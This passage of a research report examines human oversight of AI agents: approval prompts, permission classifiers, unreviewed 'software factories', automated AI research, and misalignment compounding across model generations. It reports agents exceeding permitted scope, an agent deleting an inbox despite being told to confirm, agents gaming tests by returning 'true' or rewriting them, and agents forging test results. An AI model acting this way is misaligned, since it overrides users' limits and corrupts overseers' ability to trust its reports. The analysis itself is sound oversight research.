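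Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, but acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product's default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

The reasons people interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do it. In 32% of interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Stopping a dangerous command is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of their developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run something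 risky. People who interrupt are mostly steering the agent, and a fall in approvals is little evidence of whether anyone still needs to steer.

An interruption can come too late. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Such cases may be rare as a share of all actions. In its study, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' agents to be irreversible, but for those few, only approval beforehand helps.

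Anthropic concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer sequences of steps. It proposes that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and approve fewer actions once an agent has proved reliable. This is the better-supported position. The field study measured how often people interrupted, but not whether they did so in time, so it gives no reason to drop approval where the damage would be permanent.

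### Dangerous commands and unwanted ones

Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command. An approver may also have to know what the user wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The programmer may have meant the branches on their own computer, and deleting the copies that colleagues share may be a disaster. The command looks much the same in both cases, so even an expert in commands can't tell from it which deletion the programmer wanted.

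Anthropic's engineers found this problem when they tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent, trying to be helpful, had attempted something the user had not authorised. The classifier let 17% of these actions through. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code routine jobs such as cancelling computing tasks and deleting old files. For each job, an answer key defined what the agent was allowed to touch, but the request did not always state those limits. One request, for example, was to remove old experiment files, without specifying whose. The agents attempted 143 actions outside the permitted scope,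 and the products' automatic reviewers approved most of them: 13 of 24 for Claude Code, 28 of 35 for Qwen Code and 78 of 84 for Codex.

Of the 143 actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had looked up. Using more capable reviewers did not reliably help, since they could not infer rules that nobody had stated. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, the reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents restarted the jobs with the rules stated, none attempted anything out of scope in 384 runs.

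Codex's reviewer rates each action separately for how well the user has authorised it and how much harm it could do. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them anyway, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. It had correctly judged that the user had not agreed, but it based the final decision on the risk.

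These results probably overstate how often reviewers fail in ordinary use, because the test left requests vague on purpose. They also overstate how well the remedy works, because Yang and colleagues took the missing rules from the answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of them in advance. The study did not test whether a person answering prompts would have done better. A prompt that shows only a job number would not tell the user whose job it was.

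Yan's experiment tested people on everyday tasks instead of code. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve or block each action themselves blocked about 60% of the seven, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw prompts in plain language about familiar actions, such as buying a lounge pass, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so people had a reason to keep checking. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

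Another group in Yan's experiment had an automatic reviewer that referred doubtful actions to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. These approvals were not necessarily all mistakes. Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but in every group more than 80% of the participants who saw that request approved it, presumably because it seemed like a good idea. A user who agrees to an action gives the missing permission, whereas a classifier can only estimate whether the user would agree.

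Yang and colleagues' results suggest that people could state the limits at the start instead of approving each action as it comes up. Yan's third group tried something similar, setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups. A rule for one job, such as "delete only my own files", may be easier to commit to than a rule about all deletion, but neither experiment tested whether people can supply such rules unprompted.

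### Why supervising gets harder

The classic account of how automation makes the remaining human work harder is by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, who was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable and inefficient.
2. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
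3. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
4. Skills fade without use, and an operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.
5. The more advanced the system, the more may depend on an operator whom the system has left unprepared.

Bainbridge also argued that if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it makes little sense to ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Supervisors' experience can hide the problem for years. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

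The half-hour limit applies best to someone watching an agent run by itself. A programmer answering prompts has nearly the opposite problem of constant signals, almost all of them false alarms. Loss of skill could affect both. A programmer who no longer writes code, for example, may slowly lose the ability to judge the agent's code.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject, and they argue that prolonged use of agents weakens all three. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, approvals from tired users will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. This would be reward hacking that exploits the human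 judge, and it would make the next overseer even less careful.

The fall in the testers' performance supports the claim that attention fades within a session. Wu and colleagues' survey supports the claim that supervising is hard work. Although 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns older automation, relies on developers' self-reports, or comes from people using chatbots for other purposes, as in a study of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it occurs in a deployed agent.

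Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers make people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, group related actions for review, or require an explicit check before a consequential step. They suggest that employers enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that the reviewer does not profit from approving. They also suggest planting known errors, or "canaries", to test whether the overseer is still paying attention.

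Bainbridge had already warned that a similar method, artificially raising the rate of computer failures, would keep operators alert but also teach them not to trust the system. Planted errors could avoid this if they are rare and the employer tells staff afterwards which ones were tests. Bainbridge preferred automatic alarms, regular practice on a simulator or at the real controls, and systems that fail in obvious ways. Bainbridge argued that a plant should not be built if a failure would be too fast for a person to handle, no automatic response was reliable, and the consequences would be unacceptable.

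Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help only someone alert enough to read them, and can create trust that the agent has not earned. The third is that well-aligned AI will need no oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences depends on the human judgement that is in doubt.

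That reply does not answer a more modest argument, which is that a machine can replace a person who approves commands if it makes fewer serious mistakes than that person, even if it is not perfectly aligned. On clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier already appears to make fewer such mistakes than people do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks only to supplement human review.

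### Removing the person or redesigning the job

People who agree that human approval works badly disagree about what to do instead. Andon Labs calls the safety of a human in the loop a mirage and looks for safety elsewhere, while Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the overseer should have a better role.

A similar dispute arose over government decisions before language-model agents existed. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of software used in courts, policing, welfare and other public services. The policies depend on people catching the software's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot do this. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges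 often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the software's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

Green's larger complaint is that ineffective human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable to the public and shifting blame for its failures to the staff who operate it. But Green also rejects relying on the software alone. Green argues that an agency should have to justify using the software, produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and win public approval before starting. If officials trust a system so little that they expect people to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

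Coding differs from sentencing because a programmer can often test a result and undo a mistake, whereas nobody can test how a defendant's life would have gone under a different sentence. Green's demand for evidence still applies to both sides of the argument about agents. Those who would remove the person have good evidence that an automatic reviewer can recognise clearly dangerous commands among many harmless ones, so keeping a tired person at the prompt for that narrow job is hard to defend. They have much weaker evidence that the reviewer can tell what a user wanted, and Yang and colleagues found that it often cannot when the user has not said.

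Those who would redesign the job have a diagnosis that fits the evidence, but few of their remedies have been tested with real agents. Yan's user-written rules were a sensible redesign that gave people more say in advance, but they made protection worse. Asking people to approve plans instead of commands would give them something they can understand, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual, which leaves little evidence about how people supervise agents at work.

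The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because improving the overseer's job would probably start with removing most of the prompts. A classifier could screen routine commands, while the person set the limits of the task, answered the agent's questions about them and approved the few irreversible actions. The disagreement is over whether that person would stop enough mistakes to justify the delay. Researchers could test this by planting unwanted but harmless-looking actions in people's own projects, then comparing a classifier alone with a classifier and a person who sees only the doubtful cases.

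## Software that no person writes or reviews

Nuro's engineers still read the code that their agents wrote overnight, but StrongDM's team gave up that check as well. StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can reach which computer systems, so a fault in its code could let a stranger into a customer's database. The company set up a team of three engineers in July 2025. In February 2026 McCarthy, a member of the team, published its two rules, which are that people must not write the code and must not review it. The team calls this a software factory, while others call it a dark factory, after plants where robots work with the lights off.

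### How the factory works

If nobody reads the code, people can judge the software only by what it does. StrongDM, in *Techniques*, compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, the huge set of numbers that nobody can usefully read. The process runs roughly like this:

1. People write a specification of what the software should do. StrongDM's *The Principles* allows it to be as short as a few sentences, and a screenshot or an existing program can serve instead.
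2. People also prepare scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the software from start to finish. In one, a new employee might ask for access to the finance system and get it once a manager agrees.
3. Agents write the code.
4. Other agents play the customers and work through the scenarios, using copies of the outside services that the software depends on.
5. A language model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user.
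6. The results go back to the coding agents, which revise the code until the scenarios pass.

The team calls its measure of success satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

If the judge accepts 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. The team chose a fraction over pass or fail because much of its software contains AI agents, which may behave differently each time. But the fraction gives every failure the same weight, so 30 confusing screens would lower satisfaction as much as 30 cases in which the wrong person got into the payroll.

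Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, describes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* how they copied six services, including Okta, which handles logins, and the messaging service Slack. The engineers gave an agent each service's public documentation and had it write a program that responded to requests in the same way as the service. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, aimed to make them fully compatible with the standard code libraries that outside developers use to connect to the real services. With the copies, the team can test far beyond the real services' usage limits and simulate failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

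### Keeping the scenarios away from the agents

The team started with ordinary tests, and its agents passed the narrow ones by writing code that returned "true". For example, if a test checks that an administrator is allowed to open a database, a function that always returns "true" will pass, but it will also let everyone else in. More tests would catch this trick, but McCarthy noticed the deeper problem that an agent can rewrite a test to match faulty code when both are in the same codebase.

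The team therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see or edit them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, the examples that developers keep out of training to test whether a model has learned anything general. Willison compares the method to hiring an outside team of testers, and traces the idea of a scenario to the software tester Cem Kaner, who described scenario testing in 2003.

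A holdout set gives a fair result only if nobody uses it to improve the model. StrongDM's loop runs "until the holdout scenarios pass", so each failure gives the coding agents a little information about scenarios they have never seen. Over many rounds, the agents could fit the code to those scenarios and little else. A safer design, which McCarthy does not mention, would keep back another set of scenarios and run it once, just before release.

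Navan Chauhan, the team's third member, gives more of its working rules in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026). Chauhan does not trust an agent's report of a fix, because agents will forge test results if doing so seems likely to please the user. Chauhan wants to see a run that fails before the change and passes after it. The agent must also be free to report that it found nothing to fix, because an agent looking for a fault that doesn't exist may otherwise invent one and repair it.

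### What the results show so far

McCarthy reports how fast the factory runs its scenarios, but gives no satisfaction scores, no count of the faults customers found and no comparison with human-reviewed software. So an outsider cannot tell whether the factory's code is better or worse than ordinary code. The team did release one product, a storage system called CXDB, with about 32,000 lines of code that anyone can inspect.

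Taylor and Chauhan have since left StrongDM to help other companies build such factories. They demonstrated their method to a private audience in June 2026, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026). The host had doubted that anyone could produce good software this way and found the session deeply uncomfortable to watch. This reaction suggests that the demonstration was impressive, but it is weak evidence of how often the software fails.

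OpenAI ran a similar experiment. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product that a team there built over five months without writing any code by hand. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* adds that people did not review the code either. The product had daily users inside the company and some outside testers. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but gives no fault rate.

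The clearest report of failure comes from HumanLayer, whose engineers stopped reading their agents' code in July 2025. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) describes a fault that the agents could not fix, however the engineers prompted them. Users had lost service, and the engineers had to work out how the code was organised after months of not reading it. The company brought back human review.

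Horthy, who runs HumanLayer, blames the way developers train coding models. In a typical exercise, the model gets a real bug from an old project but not the human fix or the tests for it. After the model's attempt, the trainers undo any changes it made to the test files and run the old tests and the hidden ones. They reward the model only if every test passes. The exercise doesn't penalise code that will be hard to change a year later, so Horthy argues that models never learn to avoid writing it. StrongDM's scenarios have a similar limitation, because tangled code can behave perfectly until someone has to change it.

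This explanation is plausible, but HumanLayer sells tools for people who guide their agents closely, and Horthy concedes that no good benchmark exists to prove it. The trial also began with models from mid-2025. Willison says the November 2025 releases made coding agents significantly more reliable, although Horthy thinks newer models have barely improved at keeping a codebase in order. Tangled code will matter less if agents become good enough at working with it.

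Horthy also cites figures from Faros AI, a software analytics company, on 22,000 developers. High AI use was associated with 243% more incidents per proposed change and 31% more changes that skipped review. The figures don't separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones, so they cannot show that skipping review caused the incidents.

Few companies have gone as far as StrongDM. At the software company PostHog, agents write about 70% of proposed changes and people skim at least 80% of those, according to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* Automated review is much more common. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude now writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code,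 and one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

### When the builder and the judge share a blind spot

Fifty rounds of review are much less useful if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. An article from Stanford Law School raised this objection to StrongDM two days after McCarthy's announcement. Having a different person test the code is useful because they have different assumptions and oversights from its author. In the factory, the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. The article calls this a circularity and argues that no variety of tests can fully remove the risk that author and reviewer will miss the same fault.

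This can also happen with the copied services. Suppose the agent that builds the copy of Okta and the agent that writes StrongDM's code both misread Okta's documentation and conclude that a suspended user loses access immediately, when in fact an open session lasts another hour. The code and the copy will agree, so every scenario will pass, and the fault will appear only with the real Okta. Taylor's use of outside code libraries is a partial defence, because independently written code may expose the agents' mistakes.

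A short calculation shows how much a shared blind spot could matter:

share of changes that are faulty and released = e × m

Here e is the share of changes that contain a fault, and m is the chance that the judge misses it. If 5% of changes are faulty and the judge misses 10% of faults, then 5% × 10% = 0.5% of changes are released with a fault, or 50 in every 10,000.

Now suppose that half of the faults lie in a blind spot that the builder and the judge share. The judge misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so

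m = (0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 55%

and 5% × 55% = 2.75% of changes are faulty and released, or 275 in every 10,000. The judge is just as good as before at finding faults outside the blind spot, but more than five times as many get through.

Adding judges helps far less when they all have the same blind spot:

| | No shared blind spot | Half of all faults in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.5% | 2.75% |
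| Two judges | 0.05% | 2.53% |
| Any number of judges | Approaches 0% | Never below 2.5% |

The table assumes that the judges' other mistakes are unrelated. A single judge misses 275 faults, 250 of which it could never have detected. Sending rejected code back for another attempt does not fix those 250, so satisfaction can climb towards 100% while they remain.

The figure of one half is only an illustration, and StrongDM has not published a real one. Research on other tasks suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. The more accurate the models were, the more their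 errors coincided. Models acting as judges also overrated weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

The 60% cannot go directly into the formula because it describes cases in which both models are already wrong, while the formula requires the proportion of the builder's faults that the judge would miss. A judge in a software factory also sees the program run, so it can easily notice a crash. It is more likely to miss the builder's faults where both models misunderstand what the customer wanted or how an outside service behaves.

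A company cannot easily measure how much its models' errors overlap by comparing the models with each other, either. Statistical methods that estimate error rates without knowing the right answers typically assume that the models err independently, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these methods fail when the models share errors. StrongDM would need to find faults in another way, for instance through customers' reports or by having engineers read a random sample of the code.

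### Human reviewers, other models and proofs

The most obvious reply is that human reviewers miss faults too. If a person working alone missed 60% of them, 3% of all changes would get through with faults, slightly more than with the model judge that has a large blind spot. Stanford Law School's article accepts that agents' code may well turn out better than people's.

But a reviewer who is worse than the model can still be useful. If the same person checks what the model has approved, and their misses are unrelated to the model's, the share of faulty changes released falls from 2.75% to 2.75% × 60% = 1.65%. This benefit depends on the person reading the code carefully. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, added almost nothing to its classifier, and an engineer reviewing thousands of lines may do no better. In the survey Kerner reports, only 26% were very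 confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. To justify a ban on human review, StrongDM would have to show that reviewers catch little that the judge misses, or that what they catch is not worth the delay.

A second possibility is to have a different model judge the work. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, recommends separate agents for building and reviewing once a system runs mostly by itself. Using a different model should help, but perhaps not much. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. In a larger set of models, the difference was about 7 points. Most of the agreement on wrong answers remained when the companies differed.

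Even judges of different kinds can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared general language models with another type of judge, called a decision model, at grading work against written criteria. In that 2026 study, the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors. Horthy also argues that a model able to recognise good code would probably have written it in the first place. That is too strong as a general rule, since checking work is often easier than producing it, but it is more convincing for maintainability, which neither the builder nor the judge has had much training to recognise.

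When people can state exactly what they want, a program can check the code without judgement. In formal verification, a developer writes the requirement in mathematical language, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it for every possible input, not only those tested. The checker does not assess whether a user would be happy, so it cannot share the builder's blind spots.

The requirement itself still has to be right. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and requires only that the items in its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement without doing the job, as in the "return true" trick, and a checker will accept the proof. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A developer could probably write an exact requirement for "nobody outside the finance team can open the payroll", but nobody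 can write one for "the access request page is easy to understand".

Osmani, in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026), proposes a rule that also covers simpler checks. Agents may write code that no person reads when the check on it is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. An example is a nightly job that corrects a single type of minor coding fault and proposes one small change. Osmani would keep people reading code where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in login systems. StrongDM's product controls access to other systems, so Osmani would want people to read its code.

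### The person who writes the specification

StrongDM's *Factory* still reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. Chauhan writes that the goal is to remove yourself from the loop entirely, but prefers a factory in which routine changes go through automatically and "the scary stuff" waits for a person. Chauhan describes engineers as moving from being in the loop to being on the loop.

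Much of the remaining work is writing down what engineers used to know without saying. An engineer can see at a glance that a page looks wrong, or know that a customer who wrote "Slack" meant a particular corporate version of it. An agent lacks this knowledge unless someone supplies it, and Chauhan traces almost every bad run to a poor description of the task. The team may also use models to draft some of its scenarios, since McCarthy's article shows a tool for curating "synthetic" ones. If so, someone has to read the drafts, and may approve them as carelessly as people approve commands.

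The calculation leaves out errors in the specification, because e counts only the faults that someone has defined as faults. Suppose nobody writes down that a dismissed employee must lose access at once, and the agents build a system that updates its list of employees every night. Every scenario passes and satisfaction is 100%, but a dismissed employee can still download the customer database that afternoon. Someone reading the code might have noticed the nightly update and asked whether it was soon enough. If nobody reads the code, people have to ask that question while writing the specification, so the specification needs the careful, independent review that the code used to get.

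Osmani no longer thinks a person must read every line, but argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that every change still needs some review, which agents can sometimes provide, and a person who owns the decision to release it. Chauhan likewise holds that engineers remain "on the hook" for what they ship. The person who owns the decision to release the nightly update would therefore be responsible for a choice they may never have known the agents made.

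## AI research carried out without people

Nuro's research agents work overnight to raise scores that people chose. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that applies the same idea to training language models. His stated goal, as quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, is for agents to advance research as fast as possible and indefinitely, "without any of your own involvement". Such research can produce a better agent, which then carries out the next round, so mistakes can spread from one agent to the next, which faults in StrongDM's software cannot do.

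### How autoresearch works

Autoresearch has three main files. One holds a person's instructions, one prepares the data and computes the score, and one trains a small language model. The agent may edit only the training file. It cannot install new software packages or change the scoring, as techntrek (2026) explains. The loop runs like this:

1. A person writes a research brief in ordinary language.
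2. The agent reads the brief and edits the training file. It may change the model's design, its settings or the method that adjusts its weights.
3. The program trains a model for exactly five minutes.
4. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data.
5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.
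6. The agent returns to step 2 and tries something else.

The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode the text:

score = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ)

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave each piece of text before seeing it, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Better predictions give a lower score. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into pieces of different sizes.

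The loop resembles the Bayesian optimisation that Shahriari and colleagues described, except that a language model proposes each trial and can rewrite the whole training program instead of adjusting a fixed list of settings. No human approves or watches the experiments during the run, but a person still writes the brief, and the agent saves its successful edits in a version history that people can inspect. In his announcement, reproduced by Garry's List, Karpathy suggested comparing how much progress different briefs produce, which makes writing the brief the researcher's main job.

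### What 700 experiments found

*AutoResearch* (rajveer43, 2026) describes a run of about two days in which an agent tried roughly 700 changes. About 20 of them improved the score, and together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. This is a strong case for removing the person, because a failed experiment took only five minutes of computing and harmed nobody. Asking for approval each time would only have caused delay, and few researchers would want to supervise roughly 680 failed experiments.

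The main worry, as with StrongDM's scenarios, is that the agent may have fitted its work to the text on which it judged every change. If a worthless change had a 1% chance of appearing to help, 700 attempts would produce about seven false improvements, a third of the number it found. But the gain on a larger model is good evidence that the changes were not all flukes.

The five-minute limit also restricts what the agent can discover. The agent will throw away a change that helps only after hours of training, or only in combination with another change. The scoring file prevents the agent from editing the test, but the agent cannot tell if a person chose the wrong test.

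### Plans to automate the whole of research

Autoresearch improves a single program, as measured by a single score. In 2024, Sakana AI, a company that develops AI for research, announced a broader system, the AI Scientist, and called it "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". The AI Scientist proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes a paper on the results and reviews it. Sakana AI later said it aimed to build an agent that could carry out the entire machine learning research lifecycle.

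The company has met that aim in the sense that the system can perform every step. An improved version produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and reviewers accepted one, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who published the work in *Nature*, acknowledge that workshops have a substantially lower standard for acceptance than the main conference.

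The first version's automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of about 69%, which is the average of its accuracy on papers that deserved acceptance and on papers that did not. Guessing would score 50%. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, hopes to create communities of AI agents that build on their own discoveries, according to UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). If those agents relied on a reviewer this unreliable, they would also build on many mistakes.

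In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research "under human direction", including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

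The words "under human direction" are important because, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports that its agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this as a measure of how much work the company hands over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

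OpenAI now expects the full AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions. OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision. The company admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors without people.

In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but it has published no deadline for automating the work fully. It adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as making this the core of its business plan. But according to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), Anthropic told investors in November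 that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

### How much faster research has become

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

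METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found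 most informative, saying it could help other developers.

On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can meet it in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest model is not close to doing. Or it can observe or expect progress in one year that would once have taken two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. Anthropic relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

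Including expectations makes sense because a benchmark shows that research has sped up only after it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in time. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than past results, and Zinner notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

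In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, though it agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed it.

### The pressure on the people who remain

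If overall progress has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so progress on methods has tripled.

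Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, then in a standard economic model

progress on methods = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Labour would have to rise ninefold to triple progress without more computing for experiments. Cotra allows that progress on methods may be only two to three times faster, which would require a four- to ninefold rise. She then raises the estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, and she calls the estimate very uncertain.

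At anything like that speed, people become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic has already found that human code review holds up its work. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original work that people still do at their old pace, and s is how many times faster agents do the rest. If people keep 10% of the work and agents do the rest ten times faster, the whole process speeds up about 5.3 times. Even with infinitely fast agents, the speedup could not exceed ten times. The faster the agents become, the more a company gains by removing the last people. This is the strongest practical argument for full automation, but it covers only the time people take and leaves out any mistakes they catch.

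### Errors that pass to the next generation

In ordinary software, a missed fault usually stays in the product until someone finds it. In AI research, the product can become the next researcher. The objection that follows from this has five steps:

1. Agents help to write the training code, exercises and tests for the next model, and may grade its answers.
2. If the agents' aims differ slightly from what people intended, their work may give the next model the same flaw.
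3. That model then takes over as builder and judge, with the shared blind spots that already weaken review in a software factory.
4. People understand less of the work in each round, so they become less likely to notice.
5. An error that would have been easy to correct at the start may therefore last, or grow, until nobody can correct it.

Suppose a model is slightly biased toward answers that look finished over answers that are right. When it grades its successor's answers, it scores polished ones higher, and the successor learns a stronger bias toward polish. Each new model might still score higher than the last.

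Anthropic itself raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment, meaning aims that differ from what developers intended, could "compound" as models build their successors. Whether they would compound depends on how well people and tests correct them. In a simplified model, let eₙ be the size of the error in generation n:

eₙ₊₁ = r × (1 − c) × eₙ + u

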